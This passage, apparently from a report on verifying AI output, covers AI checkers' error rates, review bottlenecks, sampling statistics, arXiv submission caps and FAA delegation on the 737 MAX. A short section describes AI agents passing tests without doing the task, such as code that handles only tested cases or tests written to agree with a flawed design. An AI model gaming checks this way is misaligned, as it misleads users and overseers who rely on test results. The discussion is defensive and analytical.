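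Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in published papers, one at a time. The system detected 64 percent of them. It caught 76 percent of errors of technical correctness but only 45 percent of those about a paper's significance. A single request to a language model, without the system's separate stages, caught 43 percent overall. Real errors could be harder to detect than these, since a language model both wrote the planted errors and judged whether the reviews had caught them.

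### Passing a test without doing the task

All these error rates apply only if the producer is not working against the check. But an AI agent may find a way to pass a test without doing what its user wanted, for example by writing code that handles only the cases in the test.

When agents do a lot of work, even a low rate of failures that tests miss adds up. If 1 percent of an agent's tasks passed their tests without giving users what they wanted, there would be about ten such failures in every 1,000 tasks.

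An agent that writes both a design and its tests can make them agree without making either correct. A team can reduce this risk by storing the tests where the agent can't change them, keeping some secret, and rerunning the finished design on a separate system. None of this helps if the tests leave out something important.

### What AI checking costs

AI checking can cost very little. Goli and colleagues spent about 11 cents on each design, and Homs and colleagues about €0.50 on each snapshot. Following up on the results can cost far more. Suppose an agent writes 15 tests for 11 cents and three raise false alarms. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to dismiss each one, that hour of work costs several hundred times as much as the tests.

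Checking every action an AI agent takes can also take a lot of resources. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of checking an agent as it tried to fix 500 real software problems. Their method uses a small AI model to score each action the agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model chooses one.

| Method | Problems solved | Cost |
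|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Small model scores actions and compares alternatives at 3.4% of steps | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Agent compares alternatives at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Agent makes three full attempts and picks one | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| Perfect choice among three attempts | 82.2% | 3.00 |

Checking every step more than tripled the cost and brought no improvement. Selective checking raised the cost by 9 percent and solved about nine more problems, so each extra solution cost about four times as much as an average one. The 9 percent excludes the cost of running the small model, which Zou and colleagues counted as zero. The gain is modest, since results varied by about a percentage point between runs, but a second agent improved by a similar amount.

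The last two rows show a verification bottleneck inside the AI system, where the agent often produced a correct solution but could not recognize it. At least one of the three attempts was correct for 82.2 percent of the problems, so a perfect checker would have raised the success rate by almost seven percentage points. The agent's own choices raised it by less than half a point.

### The case for and against AI checkers

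The best argument for AI checkers is that they can be useful without being reliable. Once an AI system has pointed out a specific fault, a person or a tool can often confirm it, so a false alarm wastes some time but a correct report may prevent a respin. AI checkers also examine things that people skip, such as the code behind a scientific paper, and many designs would otherwise get no careful check. Where a person has already checked, a second checker catches some of the faults they missed, even when the two miss mostly the same ones.

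The best argument against relying on AI checkers is that they may approve faulty designs. An approval is harder to confirm than a fault, and there is little evidence on how often AI checkers approve faulty work. The chip studies mostly measured coverage and false alarms, and the rate from the AAAI system is for planted errors. A checker's record may also look better than it should if AI systems revise new designs until that same checker accepts them.

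People may also become less careful when they know an AI system has already checked a design. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10 percent of faults, and the team adds an AI checker that misses 36 percent, as the AAAI system did with planted errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss 3.6 percent. But if the reviewer starts to skim and misses 30 percent, together they miss 10.8 percent, more than the reviewer missed alone. If the reviewer and the AI tend to miss the same faults, a smaller decline in the reviewer's care would leave the team worse off.

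AI checkers are therefore easier to justify when they add to a team's existing checks than when their approval replaces one. To find out whether its reviewers have become less careful, a team can plant known faults in some designs, count how many both the AI and the reviewers miss, and remove the faults before anyone uses the designs.

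## Deciding what people check when they cannot check everything

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests, which are submitted code changes that it accepted. It reached the target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how reviewing changed along the way, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

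### A company that doubled its output

Developers who adopted AI early were already more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated AI's effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that developer started using AI, then adjusted for changes over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer's output rose by 40 percent while those colleagues' output rose by 10 percent, the estimated effect of AI would be a rise of about 27 percent (1.4/1.1 ≈ 1.27).

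Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its old level with continued use. The rest of the increase occurred for everyone at once in early 2026, and it is unclear from the data how much of it AI caused. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

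The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of changes does not measure their value, and in Demirer's study, described earlier, software releases rose much less than code did.

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, because more developers were also contributing. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled.

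| Share of pull requests that received | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages don't show how much more reviewing people were doing. Before the mandate, people reviewed 89 of every 100 pull requests. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before the mandate, and people reviewed about 211 of them. They were reviewing more than twice as many as before, but the number that no person reviewed had risen ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

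The median reviewer also came to approve roughly twice as many pull requests a month without comment, while still commenting on about three. Most of the extra reviewing was probably quick, although a reviewer may read a change carefully and have no comments.

The queue behaved much as the earlier formulas would predict. Most pull requests moved fast, but the slowest tenth took longer and longer during 2025, reaching at least 66 hours from the first saved change to the end of review. That figure fell in 2026 because more changes skipped human review. Among changes that a person commented on, the slowest tenth still took about 73 hours or more, up from 63 before the surge.

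### What a flat revert rate can show

Less human review did not lead to an obvious rise in faults. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo changes already in the software, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If a large share of the new code had broken the product within days, developers would have had to undo much of it.

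A flat revert rate is weaker evidence about faults that take longer to appear. People have to notice a fault before they can revert the change, so the revert rate depends on both how many changes are faulty and how many of those faults people notice. Suppose 4 percent of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of them. The revert rate is 2 percent. If 8 percent are faulty but developers, who now read less of the code, notice and revert only a quarter of them, the rate is still 2 percent. The study does not show that this happened, but a flat rate does not rule it out.

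Some problems seldom lead to a revert. A security hole may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it, and code that is hard to understand mainly slows down whoever has to change it later. Developers may also fix a bad change instead of undoing it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, while pull requests in general grew 1.8 times. He et al. could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

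Even at a constant rate, 3.1 times as many changes lead to 3.1 times as many reverts.

He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to track the code that people no longer read. Four common ways to make that decision are screening with quick tests, checking a random sample, limiting submissions, and letting producers do some of the checking.

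### Cheap tests first

Staged screening puts every design through a quick test and saves the slower test for the ones that pass. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidate materials, of which 100 would work, and needs a day to make and measure each one. A computer program that takes a minute per candidate passes 90 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones. That leaves 90 good candidates and 495 bad ones, so the laboratory has 585 days of work instead of 10,000. The program also rejects ten good materials, which the laboratory won't identify because it doesn't measure rejected candidates.

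Ranking materials by a quick test can also favor the wrong candidates, because an error in the data that makes a material look better than it is moves it toward the top. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) reports an example in which AI agents searched a shared database of porous materials for one with a high capacity. At least ten agents noticed something odd about the winning material, such as its low density, its bare copper atoms or its unusually large share of empty space, and each took the oddities as the reason for its exceptional performance. One even calculated that the copper atoms had an unbalanced charge of +8, then balanced it with negative groups that were not in the file. Running more agents would not have helped, because they all used the same database. An audit before the search had found 406 entries in it with inconsistent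 charges.

The costly test at the end is supposed to catch such mistakes, so its quality matters a great deal. That was the main issue in the dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its team used calculations to choose compounds that should be stable, and robots mixed and heated powders to make them. Software identified each product from how it scattered X-rays. In 2023 the team reported that the laboratory had made dozens of new compounds in 17 days.

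The software used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of a crystal until its calculated X-ray pattern matches the measured one. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) explains that the method is hard to automate fully because a wrong model can score well on the standard measure of fit and a right one can score badly.

Leeman and colleagues doubted that the A-Lab's automated refinements were reliable. They also argued that its team had neglected disorder, in which atoms of different elements randomly share the same positions in a crystal. A known disordered compound can produce nearly the same diffraction pattern as a predicted ordered one, so the software could report a new material when the robots had made a known one.

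In 2026 the A-Lab team published a correction that, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), upheld 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. The correction also narrowed the claim of novelty, so that "new" now means new to the platform that made the predictions and not necessarily new to science. The amended result of 36 compounds from 57 targets is still an impressive success rate for robots working from calculations, but it is much weaker evidence that they discovered anything.

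People have since become more involved in the final check. *The Precursor Genome* (2026) describes a set of 1,035 samples, released by the A-Lab in July 2026, for which software proposed identifications and researchers confirmed or rejected them. The researchers could not reliably identify a small fraction of the candidate compounds. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends confirming products with a second, different kind of measurement, and counting attempts, reported successes and confirmed successes separately.

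Predicted materials raise similar doubts before they reach a laboratory. Cheetham and Seshadri examined the large set of crystals predicted by GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, and found little evidence that the candidates were at once new, credible and useful. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a paper that reports in its title that MatterGen, a Microsoft system for proposing materials, "predicts compounds from the training dataset". To catch that mistake, someone has to search the records of what chemists have already made, because measuring a sample can show that a compound is real but not that it is new.

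### Checking a random sample

A team can also check a random sample of designs to estimate the fault rate among all of them. If it checks 300 and finds no faults, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of all the designs are faulty. If 1 percent were faulty, each random pick would have a 99 percent chance of being sound, so the chance that all 300 were sound would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. A higher fault rate would make that chance even lower. In general, if n random checks find no faults, the team can be 95 percent confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n.

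The size of the batch hardly matters, so 300 checks can support this conclusion about 10,000 designs or a million. That makes sampling attractive when AI produces designs quickly. But if 1 percent of 10,000 designs are faulty, there are 100 faulty designs, and the team does not know which they are. If only one of the 10,000 is dangerous, the sample has a 97 percent chance of missing it.

Reviewers who pick the designs that look suspicious will probably find more faults, but they can't use the result to estimate the fault rate in the rest. If reviewers notice only half the faults in the designs they check, 300 clean reviews show only that the rate is below about 2 percent.

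Sampling is least useful for failures that must be extremely rare. The Pentium's division bug affected about one in nine billion random divisions, so by the 3/n rule, Intel would have needed 27 billion correct random divisions to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was lower than that. A computer can do that many, but this kind of testing is far less practical for the software that controls an aircraft.

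In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to measure the reliability of such systems by testing. Some life-critical systems must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that only just met this standard would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed, so a team testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the team would wait 114 years, and these systems are so expensive that a team can rarely test more than ten. A single failure would also give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

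Engineers had hoped to save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as the experimenters removed bugs. The system in their example handles ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so the chance of failure per input must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the program kept improving at the same pace, it would meet that standard once testers had removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd.

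Testing can be practical for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. Butler and Finelli consider this too optimistic for most real systems, because those that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one. Testers also have to check whether each output is right, which can take longer than running the program.

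Evidence from outside the tests can also reduce the amount of testing needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a statistical method for self-driving cars that starts with engineers' existing confidence in a car's reliability and updates it after miles driven without a failure. If they were already fairly confident, the number of test miles needed could become feasible. The result then depends on whether that initial confidence was justified, and the miles count only if the software stays the same. A team whose AI system rewrites the software every week would have to start again each time or show that the changes could not affect the result.

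Sampling works well for faults that are fairly common and not disastrous, such as spelling mistakes in a product's menus. For very rare failures, people need other evidence, such as a proof or an analysis of how the system could fail. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise finds that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

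### Limiting what comes in

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, limits how much its checkers receive. Volunteer moderators decide whether each submission meets basic scholarly standards. They had 20,569 submissions to handle in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026) adds in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

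Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Moderators used to limit unusually prolific submitters at their own discretion, which was workable when papers took a long time to write. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose, reaching a record 42,152 in October, 4.4 percent more than in September. Doubling in two years means growth of about 3 percent a month, so there was no sign of a slowdown. One month is too short to judge the policy, though, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

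The cap may affect few people. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out. It also doesn't limit newcomers who send one paper each, even if there are a thousand of them.

The cap may be better judged by moderation delays than by total submissions, which could keep rising even if the cap helps. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

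A cap limits good papers as well as bad ones. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have, even though researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can get from one result to the next in days. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, so a researcher with three sound results in a month may have to hold one back.

The number of papers is also growing unevenly across fields. The economics blogger paulgp compared several sources of working papers and found that growth had sped up much less than talk of a deluge suggests. In machine learning, the number of papers grew by 18 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 and at the same rate from 2024 to 2026. A single cap for every subject may therefore be stricter than some fields need.

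arXiv has tried more selective limits too. In late 2025 it stopped accepting computer-science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. The Decoder explains that arXiv lacks the resources for in-depth checks and relies on outside reviewers as a filter. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. Authors also risk a year's suspension if they submit unchecked AI output, but CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv acts only on "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist. An author who removes the obvious signs can escape the penalty without having checked anything else.

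Polished writing used to help reviewers decide which papers deserved their time. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that a well-written paper served as "proof of work", because producing one took months and few people would spend that long on worthless research. The signal was imperfect but useful. Suppose half of all submissions rest on careful research, and that 80 percent of the careful papers and 20 percent of the careless ones are well written. A well-written paper then has an 80 percent chance of resting on careful research. If AI makes every paper well written, that chance falls to 50 percent. If easier writing also raises the share of careless papers to three-quarters, it falls to 25 percent.

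Reviewers then have to read much more of a bad paper before they can reject it, so each one takes longer just as more arrive. A cap on submissions or an endorsement requirement restores some of the lost barrier to submitting. An author limited to two submissions a month has a reason to send the best two.

Kostakos proposes a different remedy, in which authors would submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length. People would read the brief to judge whether the work was worth doing, and AI systems would use the appendix to rerun the code and recalculate the statistics. This would save reviewers a lot of reading, but it would also mean trusting the AI checks of everything in the appendix, and Kostakos leaves open who would audit them.

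Open-source software projects have the same problem with strangers' code. Ronacher writes in *The Final Bottleneck* that the OpenClaw project had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting in February 2026. A pull request becomes less useful as it waits, because the rest of the code keeps changing until it no longer fits. Its author may have lost interest by then.

Some projects have stopped paying for reports instead. The developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, used to pay people who found security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the rewards in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many written with AI. The share of reports that described a real flaw had fallen from more than 15 percent in earlier years to less than 5 percent in 2025. Ending the rewards reduces the incentive to submit made-up flaws, but also the incentive for skilled researchers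 to look for real ones.

### Letting the producer do the checking

A checker with too few people can let the producer do some of the checking and then supervise the producer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done this for decades, because it has to approve every new airliner and has far fewer engineers than the manufacturers. Since 2009, Boeing has had an Organization Designation Authorization, under which some of its employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules. By 2019, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

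Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and delegating routine decisions to them lets the FAA concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous. But the FAA relies on Boeing for much of the information it needs to identify what is new or dangerous.

This went wrong with the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing first presented it to the FAA as a system for rare maneuvers at high speed. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far each time it activated. MCAS relied on a reading from one sensor, and Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct a malfunction.

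By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. FAA test pilots knew about a change to MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the inspector general they had not known about it. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two 737 MAXs, which crashed, killing 346 people.

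Delegation's share of the blame is hard to determine. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess it independently. Without delegation, more FAA engineers would have studied the flight controls and might have questioned the reliance on a single sensor. But they would have started from Boeing's documents, which did not present MCAS as a complete system. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training, a deception that could have succeeded even if the FAA had checked everything itself.

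The employees who do the delegated checks can also come under pressure. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. An engineer who delays a new aircraft may cost their own employer a great deal of money.

In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed the rules to try to make sure that the FAA sees the riskiest parts of a design. The FAA must now approve each company employee who makes decisions on the agency's behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with those employees. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS. Before the FAA can delegate decisions about a critical design feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

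In February 2024, a group of experts that Congress had required reported that some of these Boeing employees still feared retaliation for raising problems. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. The fault was in one aircraft, not the design, but it led the FAA to limit intake as well, by capping 737 MAX production at 38 a month. The FAA raised the cap to 42 in October 2025.

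In 2025 the FAA gave Boeing back some of its authority. It renewed the company's authorization for three years from June 2025. After the crashes, the FAA had also taken over the final certification of each 737 MAX, and it later did the same for the 787. Since late September 2025, Boeing and the FAA have certified some of these aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch the aircraft being built, when they may catch mistakes that are hard to see once the aircraft is finished.

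Delegation also differs from the certificates described earlier. A programmer who writes a packet filter does the work of proving that it is safe, but the operating system can check the proof in milliseconds without trusting the programmer. Boeing's employees could not supply a comparable proof for a claim about how quickly pilots would react, so the FAA had to trust their judgment or repeat the work.

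### What each method leaves unchecked

| Method | What nobody checks closely | Who is likely to bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staged screening | Designs that fail the cheap test | People who would have used the good ones |
| Random sampling | Designs outside the sample | Users of the faulty ones |
| Limiting intake | Designs turned away or never submitted | Their authors, and people who would have used them |
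| Delegation | Whatever the producer overlooks or does not report | Users of the product |

Screening and intake limits mostly keep unchecked designs out of use. The drawback is usually that good designs are missed, such as a material that nobody makes or a bug fix that nobody reads. Sampling and delegation let designs into use that no independent person has examined. They suit products whose faults people can find and fix later, but are much harder to justify for an aircraft.

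Checking a small random sample can also show how well the other three methods are working. A laboratory could make a few of the materials that its program rejected, and an open-source project could read some of the contributions it would normally close. A regulator could repeat some of the checks it had delegated, without announcing in advance which ones. The software company could have had experienced engineers review 300 randomly chosen changes that only an AI had reviewed. This would have taken far less time than reviewing all such changes, and would have given the company better evidence of their quality than the revert rate did.

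## The argument that human checking will limit the use of AI output

When a software company produces more code than its reviewers can read, it can hire more reviewers or let some changes through unread. If AI makes most kinds of work cheap to produce, the whole economy could face a similar choice. The argument that it will has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The cost of producing work with AI falls faster than the cost of checking it.
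2. People must do part of the checking.
3. Output that nobody has checked is not worth using, or not safe to use.
4. Therefore, the amount of checking that people can do limits how much AI output is of use.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people can. The paper argues that growth will come to depend on "human verification bandwidth", the amount of work that people have time to check and take responsibility for.

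Even if checking limits the use of AI output, that limit could rise a long way. Suppose a design costs $1,000 to produce and $1,000 to check, so $1 million pays for 500 checked designs. If production falls to $10 per design and checking to $250, checking makes up 96 percent of the total cost, but the same $1 million pays for more than 3,800 checked designs. The argument's premises imply that checking will become the main expense, but useful output could still keep growing.

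### Two costs and four kinds of work

Catalini and colleagues imagine all the tasks in the economy arranged from the easiest to automate to the hardest and numbered from 0 to 1. In the simplest version of their model, having AI do task i costs:

i / K

Here K combines computing power with the knowledge that AI can draw on. AI takes over a task when this cost falls below a worker's wage, w, so its share of all tasks is wK, up to a maximum of 1. If AI can do 30 percent of tasks for less than a worker, doubling K raises the share to 60 percent.

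Checking the result of a task costs:

w × t / S

In this formula, t is the time before events show whether the work was right, and S is the checkers' accumulated experience. A programmer learns of some mistakes in milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years. A long wait makes a check expensive even if it takes few working hours, because somebody remains responsible for any error not yet found. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can sometimes predict the outcome without waiting.

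People check a task only if the cost is below some budget, B, so t must be less than BS/w. If that limit is ten weeks, a 40 percent fall in experience lowers it to six, and people no longer check work whose results take eight weeks to appear.

The two costs divide work into four kinds. The names are from Catalini and colleagues, and the examples are only illustrations.

| Kind of work | Does AI cost less than a worker? | Can people afford to check it? | Possible example |
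|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | A short piece of code |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | A ten-year business strategy |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Restoring an antique clock |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Founding a company in a new industry |

This would explain why people first adopted AI for chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds.

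The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can afford to check. It can understate the risk, which comes from tasks that AI can do affordably but people can't afford to check. Suppose AI can affordably do 60 percent of tasks and people can afford to check 50 percent, so the gap is 10 percentage points. If only 30 percent of tasks are in both groups, AI can do another 30 percent that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from these tasks, but they use the gap as a rough gauge of it.

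### The supply of future checkers

People learn to check work partly by doing that kind of work themselves. An accountant who has prepared hundreds of tax returns knows where the mistakes usually are. Catalini and colleagues argue that automating junior work removes this training and so leaves fewer people able to check work later. They call this the "missing junior loop".

In the model, the stock of experience grows with practice and loses a fixed share each year. Suppose workers add one unit a year and the stock loses 10 percent a year. The stock settles at ten units, where gains and losses are equal. If AI takes over 60 percent of the practice and nothing replaces it, the stock eventually falls to four units. But it would still be about 7.6 after five years, so a profession could automate most of its junior work long before anyone noticed a shortage of good checkers.

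Experts may also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections to AI output become training data. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". Experts as a group might be better off refusing to supply the data, but each expert gains by taking the paid work, since someone else will do it otherwise.

The best evidence they cite is a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaced people's work, while employment was stable or growing where AI mostly assisted them. This suggests that firms are hiring fewer beginners for some jobs, but it doesn't show that checking has become worse, which would take years to appear.

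Practice in simulations could replace some of the lost experience. Catalini and colleagues see a limit to this, because any task that people could simulate perfectly could also be automated. But an imperfect simulation can still be useful. Pilots practice engine failures in simulators, and reviewers could practice on designs with planted faults.

Researchers could also use planted faults to test the whole claim, by giving the same faulty designs to reviewers who had done years of junior work themselves and to reviewers who had left most of it to AI. If both groups had equally long careers and found the same number of faults, the loss of junior work would not be reducing the supply of checkers.

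### What the model derives and what it assumes

Some of the results follow from the equations in a few lines. More computing power increases the share of tasks that AI can do. Less practice reduces experience, which makes checks more expensive and leaves fewer tasks that people can afford to check.

However, the model's most important result is close to one of its assumptions. Computing power reduces the cost of producing work but does not appear in the formula for the cost of human checking, so the two formulas largely assume that production gets cheaper faster than checking. Catalini and colleagues also assume that automation reduces the time people spend on routine work, and they hold wages and checking budgets fixed in the core model.

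The premise that people must do part of the checking is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as production once somebody turns it into a measurement, such as an automatic software test, so the only checking left is the part people do. The definition would still fit if people checked only one design a year. The practical question is how much human checking will remain.

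They do consider AI systems that check other AI systems, but assume that the two would make such closely related errors that the work would drift away from what people want much faster than under human checks. The overlap between AI reviewers described earlier is a reason to expect faster drift, but not to assume it would be much faster.

The effect of lost experience also depends on wages. In an extension of the model, experts' wages rise faster than their experience, so a more experienced expert costs more per check. Taken literally, this implies that a loss of experience would make checks cheaper, while the core model implies that it would make them more expensive. The two results may conflict because one version describes the whole workforce and the other describes a single expert. To predict the cost of checking, the model would need to include how wages change when experts become scarce.

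Catalini and colleagues do not fit the core model to data, and their curves are illustrations. Evidence for and against each premise therefore has to come from other work.

### Is checking getting cheaper more slowly than producing?

AI's ability to produce work is growing fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measured the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI completes half the time. They define length as the time a skilled person would need. It was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. They also report that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

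Code review has not kept pace with code production at many firms. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analyzed 300 million work records from 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. AI agents made programmers more productive, but reviews took longer, included more comments and more often led to revisions. Only part of the productivity gain became extra software output, and Chen and Stratton identify review as the bottleneck. Their study is stronger evidence of a review bottleneck than Demirer's, described earlier, which did not measure review times.

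AI is also making some checks easier. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. They failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. These figures show that AI is not always better at producing work than at checking it. However, the tasks may not be equally difficult, and noticing that a training run has gone wrong is easier than deciding whether the finished model is safe.

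AI can speed up production more than checking without creating a bottleneck, if checking already takes little work. For example, AI has greatly reduced the work of writing formal proofs, which were already easy to check. Even if checking never got any faster, a mathematician could still check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis in minutes.

The premise is most convincing where people have to wait for results, as with the thirty-week endurance run for a pump.

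To refute the premise for a kind of design, researchers would have to show that the cost of checking it fell at least as fast as the cost of producing it over several years, while the false acceptance rate stayed the same. Otherwise, checking might have become cheaper only because it became less accurate.

### Must people do part of the checking?

People still take part in most AI-assisted programming at Google. AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous fall, but engineers had to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said in October that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The figure comes from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model.

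The 88 percent figure measures human involvement, not checking. An engineer who tells an agent which feature to build is steering it, even if nobody reads the code afterward. Both figures also describe what companies do now, which may reflect caution or habit as much as necessity.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't always improve a check. Suppose an AI checker misses 5 percent of faulty designs, and a tired engineer can overrule it. If the engineer approves a tenth of the faulty designs that the AI rejected, and catches none of those it passed, 14.5 percent of faulty designs get through. The engineer helps only if they catch more of the faulty designs that the AI passed than they approve of those it rejected. A fair comparison should test reviewers under their usual working conditions, including when they are tired from checking many designs in a day.

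Responsibility may be a better reason to keep a person involved. A court can fine a company, and a regulator can take away an engineer's license, but neither penalty makes sense for an AI system. However, people can be responsible for work they have not examined. A carmaker is liable for every bolt in its cars, even though machines tighten and test many of them. Responsibility creates a bottleneck only when the law or a customer requires a person to examine each design, such as when a licensed inspector must sign off on every pump.

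Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell AI output with a promise to pay if it fails. How much output a company could insure would then depend on its money as well as its reviewers' time. The company would still need to estimate the failure rate, and it can't do that for rare disasters by checking random samples.

Deciding what people want is the hardest work to remove. The company with the sorting program, for example, had to decide how to order customers who shared a surname. AI could ask about such choices or guess the answers, but only the company can confirm them. But this work grows with the number of different purposes rather than the number of designs, because people can reuse a specification.

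The premise that people must check every design is already false, because equivalence checkers approve changes to circuits without an engineer reading each one. The narrower premise that people must check new products with serious risks would be false if fully automatic checks let through no more harmful faults than checks that include people. To test this, researchers would have to follow the products long enough to find failures that take a long time to appear, and count products that worked as specified but did not meet their users' needs.

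### When use can replace a check

Sometimes the most efficient way to check something is to use it. The owner of a website can show a new page to 1 percent of visitors, have software watch for errors or a fall in sales, and restore the old page within minutes.

Suppose 5 percent of new pages are faulty, and each faulty page costs the owner $200 before the software removes it. Skipping the review then costs an average of $10 per page, so a review that costs $50 isn't worth doing.

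A 5 percent chance of a $30 million chip respin costs $1.5 million on average, so a $50,000 review that halves the risk is well worth its price. A chip company can at least discover a fault before it sells any chips, but the builders of a bridge may not discover one until people are on it, and they cannot undo a collapse.

Using a design can serve as a test of it only if somebody notices faults quickly and can undo the harm as well as the design. If a faulty web page reveals customers' medical records, its owner can restore the old page in a minute but can't make the records secret again. Some parts of a website can therefore be safe to test in use while other parts of the same site are not.

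In medicine, this kind of test can harm patients. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes one case. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool performed well in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Using it in hospitals gave a better measure of its accuracy but put patients at risk.

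Testing designs in use has a limited capacity too. Suppose a website has a million visitors a day, and the owner needs 20,000 visitors to tell whether a new page is better than the old one. If each visitor sees only one new page, the owner can test 50 pages a day. An AI system that writes 5,000 pages a day produces 100 times more than the owner can test, even though no person reviews any of them.

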